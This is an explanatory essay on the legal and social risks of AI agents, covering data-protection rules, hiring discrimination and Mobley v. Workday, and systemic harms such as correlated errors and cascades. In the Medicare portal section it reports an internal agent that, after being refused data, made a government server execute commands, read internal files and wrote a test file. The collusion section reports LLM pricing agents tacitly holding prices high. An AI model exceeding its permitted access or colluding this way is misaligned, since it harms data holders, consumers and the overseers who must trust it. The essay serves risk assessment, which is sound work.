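Britain has no finished data-protection guidance on agents. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report in January, but it was not meant as guidance, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The ICO collected evidence on agents from October 8 to November 20, 2026. Malcolm (2026), an ICO executive director, writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that guidance will follow in spring 2027.

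Existing law applies in the meantime. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, with permissions and approval thresholds proportionate to what the agent can do with personal data. The ICO also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. It doubts that one general explanation at the start is enough when the sources and recipients of an agent's data can change with every run.

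California's rules on risk assessments came into force on January 1, 2026. They apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer-privacy law that engage in certain activities, such as processing sensitive personal information or using automated technology to make significant decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education or healthcare. A business must assess a new activity before starting it and has until December 31, 2027, to assess an ongoing activity that began before the rules took effect. It must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. Separate duties for automated decisions, including giving notice and letting people opt out, apply from January 1, 2027.

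The stated goal of a Californian assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. The state's law exempts medical information that federal health-privacy rules already govern, so the requirement would largely not apply to the claims agent, though it would apply to an employer's agent that chooses among job applicants.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to obtain non-public data from a health-statistics agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions through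 the public reporting interface. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

| Date in 2026 (Australia) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a retrospective review | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that receives security tips from the public | 83 |
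| September 11 | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, sees the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 24 | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that, according to the deputy prime minister, the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual records. On this evidence, the incident was a security breach with no known privacy harm. An assessor should still take it seriously because the agent got past a restriction while doing ordinary research, and what it found depended on what the server happened to hold.

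The delay shows a gap in breach notification. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must report a personal-data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected without undue delay. If similar rules had applied and the portal had held patient records, the 72 hours would not have started on June 19, because Services Australia did not yet know about the intrusion. It could have met the deadline even though patients had spent 12 weeks unaware that their records were exposed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

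These duties fall on the organization that holds the data, as under Australia's own notification scheme. They do not clearly oblige the operator of an intruding agent to warn the victim. In this case, OpenAI knew about the incident at least 29 days before it sent the email. A deployer can close part of this gap by contract. The insurer could require its agent's developer to report any suspected access to other systems within a day, to a named person rather than a general inbox. The insurer should also search its own agent's logs for such access, because neither a contract nor a 72-hour deadline helps until someone notices the breach.

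## Civil-rights harm

American law recognizes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

A company might use a hiring agent to contact applicants, question them and choose whom to interview. Telling the agent to prefer people under 40 would be disparate treatment. Telling it to mark applicants down for gaps in employment could have a disparate impact on people with disabilities, who may have missed work through illness. The company could defend that rule by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. An applicant could still win by showing that the company had refused to adopt an equally effective practice that harmed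 the group less.

A language model can discriminate without anyone intending it. If an agent scores the same résumé lower when the name suggests the applicant is Black, it treats people differently by race, but perhaps nobody at the company or its vendor wanted that result. The applicant would then probably have to rely on a disparate-impact claim.

### Errors concentrated in one group

Suppose wheelchair users submit 2% of the health insurer's 200,000 claims a year but suffer half of the claims agent's 200 errors, because their files describe needs the agent rarely encounters. The agent's error rate is 2.5% on their claims (100 in 4,000) and about 0.05% on everyone else's (100 in 196,000). It is wrong 49 times as often on wheelchair users' claims, yet its overall error rate is 0.1%.

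Rechecking a random sample would probably not reveal the problem. A sample of 1,000 decisions would include about 20 on wheelchair users' claims, and there is a 60% chance that all 20 would be correct. The insurer should instead draw a separate sample for each group. Staff who rechecked 500 decisions on wheelchair users' claims would expect to find 12 or 13 errors.

The patients cannot see the pattern either, because each receives only one letter and discrimination usually becomes visible only when someone compares how the insurer treated different people. A job applicant may never hear from the agent at all. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that few lawsuits have been filed over AI hiring tools, which experts think may be because many applicants don't know that employers use them. A deployer therefore can't treat a lack of complaints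 as evidence that its agent is fair.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is a quick check for disparate impact in hiring. Under guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the hiring agent selects 300 of 1,000 men for interview and 210 of 1,000 women, then:

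impact ratio = 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

The ratio is below 0.8, so the company should investigate. The agent would have had to select 240 women to reach 0.8.

A ratio of 0.70 does not prove illegal discrimination. The men may have been better qualified on average, or the company may be able to justify its criteria. The gap may also be due to chance, especially if there were few applicants.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | Chance of a gap this large if both groups were equally likely to be selected |
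|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% and 21% | 0.70 | About 14% |
| 1,000 | 30% and 21% | 0.70 | About 4 in a million |
| 10,000 | 30% and 27% | 0.90 | About 3 in a million |

With 100 applicants in each group, the agent could fail the rule by chance. With 10,000, it could pass even though chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and it would have selected 300 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate. An assessor should therefore report the ratio, the number of applicants and a test of statistical significance together.

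The rule is also a poor guide for agents that approve most people. If the claims agent approves 97% of one group's claims and 90% of another's, the ratio of approval rates is 0.93, which easily passes. But the agent refuses the second group's claims more than three times as often (10% compared with 3%). The insurer should compare refusal rates, then recheck a sample of refusals from each group to estimate how many were wrong.

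### Testing an agent that makes many small decisions

A conventional screening program might give each applicant a single score, which an auditor can compare across groups. A hiring agent makes a series of choices, and small differences in how it treats different groups at each step can add up.

| Step | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent contacts the applicant | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 0.90 |
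| The agent accepts the applicant's answers | 600 of 800 (75%) | 486 of 720 (67.5%) | 0.90 |
| The agent selects the applicant for interview | 300 of 600 (50%) | 210 of 486 (43.2%) | 0.86 |
| Whole process | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |

The whole process fails the four-fifths rule even though every step passes it. An assessor should calculate the overall ratio first, then use the ratios for each step to find where the gap arises.

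Some differences in treatment would not show up in these rates. The agent might reply to men within an hour and to women the next day, or ask women harder questions. It might escalate men's doubtful applications to a recruiter but reject equally doubtful ones from women. An audit of the recruiters' decisions would miss this, because the recruiters never saw the applications the agent rejected. The company should log whom the agent contacts, how quickly it replies, what it asks and when it escalates.

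Matched applications provide better evidence of what causes a gap. Testers give a test copy of the agent two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and record every step. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the agent treats both applicants the same way 880 times, selects only the man 80 times and selects only the woman 40 times. If the name made no difference, the 120 pairs with different outcomes should divide about evenly between the man and the woman. Chance would produce a division this uneven only about three times in 10,000.

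An early difference between the runs, such as a harder question for one applicant, can change every later step. To examine a later step on its own, the testers can start both runs from the same point, for example after the two applicants have given identical answers. They should also repeat runs without changing the name, to see how much the agent's choices vary even when the name stays the same.

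Matched tests can't detect every kind of disparate impact. If the agent marks down gaps in employment, two résumés with the same gap will receive the same score, even though the rule may exclude more people with disabilities. The company therefore also needs data on how real applicants fare.

### An experiment with 361,000 résumés

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned race and sex to the applicants at random, so differences in qualifications could not systematically favor any group.

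The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, and scored Black men lower than other applicants with comparable qualifications. With a fixed cut-off score, these biases could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. An audit that compared all Black applicants with all white applicants could have partly hidden the penalty for Black men by averaging their scores with Black women's.

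A 3-point gap could easily pass the four-fifths rule, as in the example of 30% and 27%. Among 100,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group, 3,000 fewer people would still get an interview. Human recruiters show biases of a similar size. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 80,000 fictional applications to large companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about 2 points. The two experiments measured different outcomes, so they can't show whether models or recruiters are more biased. The tested models only scored résumés, without contacting or questioning anyone, and developers have since released newer models. A company should test both its recruiters and its agent before claiming that the agent is fairer.

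Adding a human reviewer may not remove the agent's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with or without advice from a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favored one race, they also favored candidates of that race, up to 90% of the time.

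### Mobley v. Workday

A central dispute in the American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* is how much recruiters rely on software. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied.

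Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could plausibly be such an agent (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She reasoned that a vendor can be liable if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

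Lin also considered a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool without knowing this have no intent to discriminate, so if the law did not cover the vendor, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Knowing about a harmful effect is not enough to prove intent. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed but has not decided whether the tools discriminate. The age claim faces a further obstacle because two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue for disparate impact under the federal age-discrimination law, though Lin disagreed with them.

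In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) found that the applicants shared an important question, namely whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over 40. The standard at this stage is low, and the main effect was to let Mobley's lawyers notify potential members. Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), and more than 15,000 did.

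The plaintiffs then sought to widen the case, asking Lin in September 2026 to certify class actions over race, sex, age and disability. They argued that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic, according to Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026). Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She has scheduled a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

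Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that employers choose which features to turn on and whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most members of the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

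If that comparison is accurate, it is harder to infer from the rejections that the software was responsible. But accounts from rejected applicants are weak evidence for either side, because most people who apply for a job don't get it. A better test would compare the impact ratio, which is older applicants' selection rate divided by younger applicants', where employers used the feature and where they did not. If the ratio were 70% with the feature and 95% without it, the feature would be a likely cause of the disparity. If it were 70% in both cases, something else would probably be the cause.

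The evidence so far does not allow that test. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data Workday handed over contain no ages. A deployer can avoid this problem by inviting applicants to state their age, race, sex and any disability, and storing the answers where the agent can't read them.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private employer that doesn't provide public services does not have to do this assessment for a hiring agent, even though screening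 job applicants is a high-risk use, but it may still need to do a data protection impact assessment.

A bank with a lending agent would have to include six elements:

1. The process in which it will use the agent, such as deciding applications for personal loans.
2. How long and how often it will use the agent, for example on 40,000 applications a year.
3. The people and groups the agent is likely to affect, including those with unusual records, such as recent immigrants with no local credit history.
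4. The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed. The bank could report refusal rates and error rates for each group here.
5. How people will oversee the agent, following the provider's instructions.
6. What the bank will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how applicants can complain.

The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, and update the assessment when any element changes. If its data protection impact assessment already covers some of these elements, the bank can build on that work. But Article 27 does not require a statistical test, so a bank could fill in all six parts without finding out whether its agent discriminates. The article also does not set a maximum level of risk, oblige the bank to consult the people affected, or settle whether benefits to other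 customers could justify the remaining harm.

The duty was to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make this enforcement a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment-discrimination law, then told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organizations that receive federal money.

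In the order, Trump argues that disparate-impact liability creates a near-automatic presumption of discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes, even if nobody intended to discriminate and everyone had the same opportunity. He says this pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforces to avoid lawsuits, when they should treat people as individuals and hire on merit. In his view, this conflicts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

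Civil-rights groups answer that a difference in outcomes is not enough to win a case, because an employer can justify a practice that the job requires. They point to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose high-school diploma and test requirements were unrelated to the work and excluded many more Black applicants than white ones. Removing such barriers helps an employer hire on merit. The groups also argue that proof of intent is often unavailable, especially when software makes the decision.

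Trump's concern about racial balancing has some basis. A company worried about an impact ratio of 0.70 might be tempted to add points to the lower group's scores. Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. But the company can lawfully look for criteria that predict performance equally well and exclude fewer people. For AI agents, the critics have the stronger argument about proof. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed early, so without disparate impact he would have had no federal claim left.

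The order does not change Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate-impact liability. The law firm Duane Morris' podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, cites Mobley's case as an example of private plaintiffs using the theory despite the order. A deployer now has less reason to expect a federal investigation, but it can still face a private lawsuit.

### State laws and Colorado's new act

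States can also apply their own discrimination laws. California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, can affect a case. In June 2026, Lin allowed applicants from outside the state to bring claims under California law, partly because they allege that Workday runs its screening tools from its headquarters there (discussed in an earlier episode of Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it in employment decisions. New York City requires yearly independent audits of some automated hiring tools and publication of their impact ratios, but sets no minimum ratio.

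Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI discrimination in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the new act, signed on May 14, 2026, drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the requirements for yearly impact assessments and a risk-management program. An assessor working from the 2024 law would prepare documents that Colorado does not require.

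The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to consequential decisions from January 1, 2027, in areas such as jobs, lending, housing and healthcare. A deployer must give notice before it uses AI to materially influence a decision. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer must explain the decision and the AI's role in it within 30 days. On request, it must tell people how to correct inaccurate personal data and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. People cannot demand correction of a score or prediction itself. The human reviewer must have authority to change the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence rather than simply default to the system's output.

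The act excludes routine scheduling and customer-service triage if they don't materially influence who gets an opportunity. A hiring agent's scheduling can influence who gets a job, for example by offering some applicants an interview slot only after the job has been filled. A company would therefore need to assess the effect of each step in the agent's contact with applicants before relying on the exclusion.

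Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so individuals cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. People can still sue under other discrimination laws, and the act sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in those cases. The act also voids contract terms that protect a party from paying for its own discriminatory acts, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A vendor whose tool discriminates may therefore be unable to shift the whole cost to its customer.

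Enforcement will probably start later than January 1. Colorado adopted its final regulations in November 2026, but the AI company xAI is challenging the act in court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the regulations to request an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The delay does not change when companies must comply.

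The act lists decisions on insurance claims, so it could cover the claims agent. However, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, warns that the act exempts many industries likely to use automated decisions. If the act applies, a wheelchair user whose claim the agent refuses could learn that AI influenced the decision, correct an error in her file and ask for human review. She would not learn that the agent wrongly decides wheelchair users' claims 49 times as often as other people's. The insurer would have to look for that pattern itself, and Colorado dropped the impact assessment that could have revealed it.

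## Systemic harm

Systemic harm arises from many agents or organizations together, and no single deployer's assessment would show it. A harm can be large without being systemic. Knight Capital's trading loss was large, but the firm could have found the danger by examining its own software, as could an insurer whose faulty update makes it overpay every claim. To identify systemic harm, an assessor can ask whether the harm would be much smaller if only one organization used such an agent. For example, if twenty employers' agents reject a qualified applicant for the same wrong reason, each employer has made one small mistake, but the applicant cannot get a job at any of them.

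AI agents can cause systemic harm in four ways: by making the same mistake, passing a failure from one system to another, keeping prices high without agreeing to do so, or reacting to an event so similarly that they make it worse.

### The same mistake in many places

Organizations that use different models may still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

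Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time, so an insurer can't read the 60% as the chance that a second model will repeat the first one's error.

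Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score résumés, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the percentages do not measure wrongful rejections.

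Another simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, had more mixed results. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the applicants it favored had more offers to choose from. Firms were most successful at hiring the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than the errors of randomly selected models.

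### A more accurate algorithm and worse hires

A shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even if nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If the algorithm underrates the best candidate, both firms may pass her over, whereas a second, independent ranking would give her another chance.

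The following example uses the Mallows version of their model. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. For each pair of candidates in the wrong order, a ranking's probability is divided by 2 for the recruiters and by 2.2 for the algorithm, so the recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | The other firm uses recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
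|---|---|---|
| This firm uses recruiters | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, both do slightly worse than if both had kept their recruiters (1.239 compared with 1.241). The two firms together miss the best candidate 12.4% of the time with the algorithm and 11.6% with recruiters.

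The loss in this example is only about 0.2%, but Kleinberg and Raghavan give one in which it is about 4%. They prove that in the Mallows model, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. In other models of ranking errors, sharing a ranking can make no difference or even help.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) puts a limit on the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. In equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its source alone, the firms' hires are worth in total at least half as much as they would be under the best possible choice of sources.

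The proof has two cases, depending on how much of the best total comes from candidates whom one firm would hire under the best choice but a rival hires first in equilibrium. If these candidates make up at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is also at least half of it, because it includes them. Otherwise, firms that switched to their best sources could expect candidates worth more than half of the best total. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the equilibrium total must already be at least that large.

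The result requires that no candidate has a negative value and that every source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. A model that systematically underrates one group can violate the second condition, and if nothing limits the size of the violation, the loss has no limit either. Both studies also count only the value of hires to firms, so they leave out the effect on an applicant whom every firm rejects.

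### Failures that spread through connected systems

In a cascade, one system's failure causes others that depend on it to fail. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads to wrong orders further along a supply chain. Suppose a shop's agent records 1,000 items in stock as 100 and orders 900 more. The wholesaler's agent treats this as a lasting rise in demand and orders 900 a week from the factory. After four weeks the factory has made 3,600 surplus items. Only the shop's agent made an error, so the wholesaler's agent, which responded reasonably to the order it received, would probably pass its own tests.

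To anticipate a cascade, an assessor needs a map of which agents depend on which. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulates such a map for 17 agents in a financial institution. When one agent failed validation, the software blocked the six agents that depended on it directly or indirectly, and the other ten kept running. That count follows from the map and the blocking rule, so it does not indicate how far real failures spread. Narayanan and Nagaraj also point out that agents can each pass their own tests and still produce an unintended result together, because no test covered how they interact.

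A bank can map its own agents but not those of its suppliers and customers. IMDA warns that outcomes become harder to test for when agents from different organizations interact, especially if a deployer cannot inspect the other systems.

The February 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare did not involve AI agents, but it showed how far a failure can spread between organizations. The company processed a large share of American medical claims, and the attack forced it to disconnect its systems, so even hospitals whose own systems worked could be unable to collect payment. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94% of hospitals reported financial effects and 74% reported effects on patient care.

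### Prices that rise without an agreement

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Each avoids cutting its price because it expects rivals to respond with cuts of their own. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether agents would do this in a simulated market with two sellers. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales in each round were:

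units sold = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

With a cost of $1 per unit, the competitive price is about $1.47. At that price, neither seller can increase its profit for that round by changing its price alone. A monopolist controlling both sellers would charge about $1.92 and earn 51% more than the two competitors combined.

In one experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers. They were told to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate, and they could not communicate. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. The experiment had 21 runs with each of two instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The instruction that repeated the goal of profit brought the sellers close to a monopolist's profits.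 Prices were lower under the other instruction, which mentioned that lower prices sell more units.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a different form of cooperation. In a market where firms choose how much of several products to sell, the agents divided the market between them.

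### From simulated markets to real ones

Small changes in how a company sets up its pricing agent can determine whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most conventional pricing algorithms end up pricing near cost in such a market. Agents that set a price every round after seeing the full price history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that received summaries of past results and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved toward the competitive level.

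The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market like that of Fish and colleagues. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history lowered prices most. Each setup had only five runs, and results varied widely between them, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Prices and profits also depended on the competitor. One conventional algorithm stayed slightly below a language-model agent's high price and took 71% of the combined profit over 300 rounds. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds.

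Real markets often have more sellers, changing costs and new competitors, all of which make high prices harder to sustain. The best-known field evidence concerns conventional software at German gas stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted algorithmic pricing. They had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices. The laboratory results therefore describe a plausible danger but don't measure how much language-model agents have raised prices in real markets.

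A seller's legal review might miss the danger because American antitrust law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices but usually allows parallel prices that firms reach independently. Companies should still expect questions. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, said in 2026, as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Crowding happens when many agents react to an event in the same way at the same time and their combined reaction makes the event worse, even if none of them makes a mistake. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The main US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint account of the crash that September.

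At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling increased the volume, so the investor's software sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

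Many other automated systems stopped trading as prices fell, which left fewer buyers. Withdrawing from a chaotic market protects a program's owner, but it harms the market if most programs do it together. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those minutes earlier.

The fall in futures ended after the exchange's system halted trading in them for five seconds. No trader could have imposed that pause on the others. The futures exchange disputed how much the investor's sale mattered, and prosecutors later blamed the crash partly on a trader in London who had placed fake orders. The traders all used conventional software. Agents built on language models are slower, but many of them could still act alike at once in other ways. For example, agents working for thousands of companies could read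 the same report about a troubled bank and withdraw the companies' deposits within minutes.

### Warnings from financial-stability bodies

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that if many firms relied on similar AI models or data, they could take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, focused on monitoring and found that authorities lacked good data on how firms use AI and how far they depend on a few suppliers.

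The experiments on correlated errors give some support to the concern that members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium raised in 2026 about firms whose models differ. But few British financial firms give agents broad autonomy yet, so the danger is probably much smaller now than it could become. These warnings describe how a crisis could develop but don't estimate its probability or cost.

### The externality argument

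An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to incur it. Applied to agents, the argument runs:

1. Each deployer gains by using the same model as others.
2. Each additional user makes a simultaneous failure more harmful.
3. Most of that harm falls on others.
4. Therefore, every deployer can make a sound decision for itself and the total can still be bad.

Suppose 50 health insurers run their agents on 50 different models, and each could save $1 million a year by switching to the same popular model. Any model has a 1% chance each year of being unavailable for a week. If one insurer's agent stops, delays cause $1 million of harm to patients. If all 50 stop at once, hospitals run short of money and postpone operations, and the harm is $10 billion.

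| Yearly amount for all 50 insurers | 50 different models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $0 | $50 million |
| Expected harm to patients | 50 × 1% × $1 million = $0.5 million | 1% × $10 billion = $100 million |

An insurer that assesses only its own outage finds an expected harm of $10,000 a year with either model, so it switches. When all 50 insurers switch, total expected harm rises by $49.5 million a year. Each insurer correctly counts the harm to its own patients but assumes that the other 49 insurers keep working.

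A deployer often gains from adopting a tool, but the gain can shrink as others adopt it too. In the hiring example, a firm gains 0.041 if it alone switches to the algorithm but only 0.012 if its rival already uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan find that when a rival uses an algorithm only slightly more accurate than a firm's recruiters, the firm can do better by keeping its recruiters. Bichler and colleagues tested agents against four conventional algorithms. The agents earned 71–72% of the combined profit, but this advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that made full use of the rival's prices.

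Whether another user of a popular model adds to the shared risk depends on what they would use instead. Two suppliers' models may make similar errors or run on the same cloud service, so choosing the less popular one may add little diversity. The popular model may also be better. If it wrongly refuses 1% of valid insurance claims and the alternatives refuse 3%, insurers that switch to it will wrongly refuse two-thirds fewer claims. But if every insurer switches, the remaining errors may be harder for patients to escape, because a new insurer would use the same model.

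The premise that others bear the harm holds best for pricing, where customers pay for the sellers' gain. It holds least well in the hiring model, where the firms that adopt the algorithm suffer the loss themselves and so have a reason to coordinate. Health insurers fall in between because they would lose some customers after a long outage but would not bear most of the harm to patients.

The argument therefore shows that sound individual assessments can add up to a bad overall outcome, but not that they usually do. The insurers' result depends heavily on the invented figure of $10 billion for the harm from a simultaneous outage. If that harm were less than $5.05 billion, the shared model would be the better choice for everyone combined. No single insurer has the information to estimate the harm.

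### What one organization can assess

A deployer can still examine its part in a systemic failure. It should begin by listing the model, cloud service and data sources behind each agent, including those its vendors use, since two vendors may depend on the same model. Such overlaps are likely because three providers supply the models for most deployments.

An organization should test its fallback by switching the agent off. If a health insurer receives 548 claims a day and has five clerks who can each decide 30 a day, a five-day outage leaves a backlog of about 2,000 claims. The insurer should assume that competitors will try to hire the same temporary staff and that its second-choice supplier will be overloaded.

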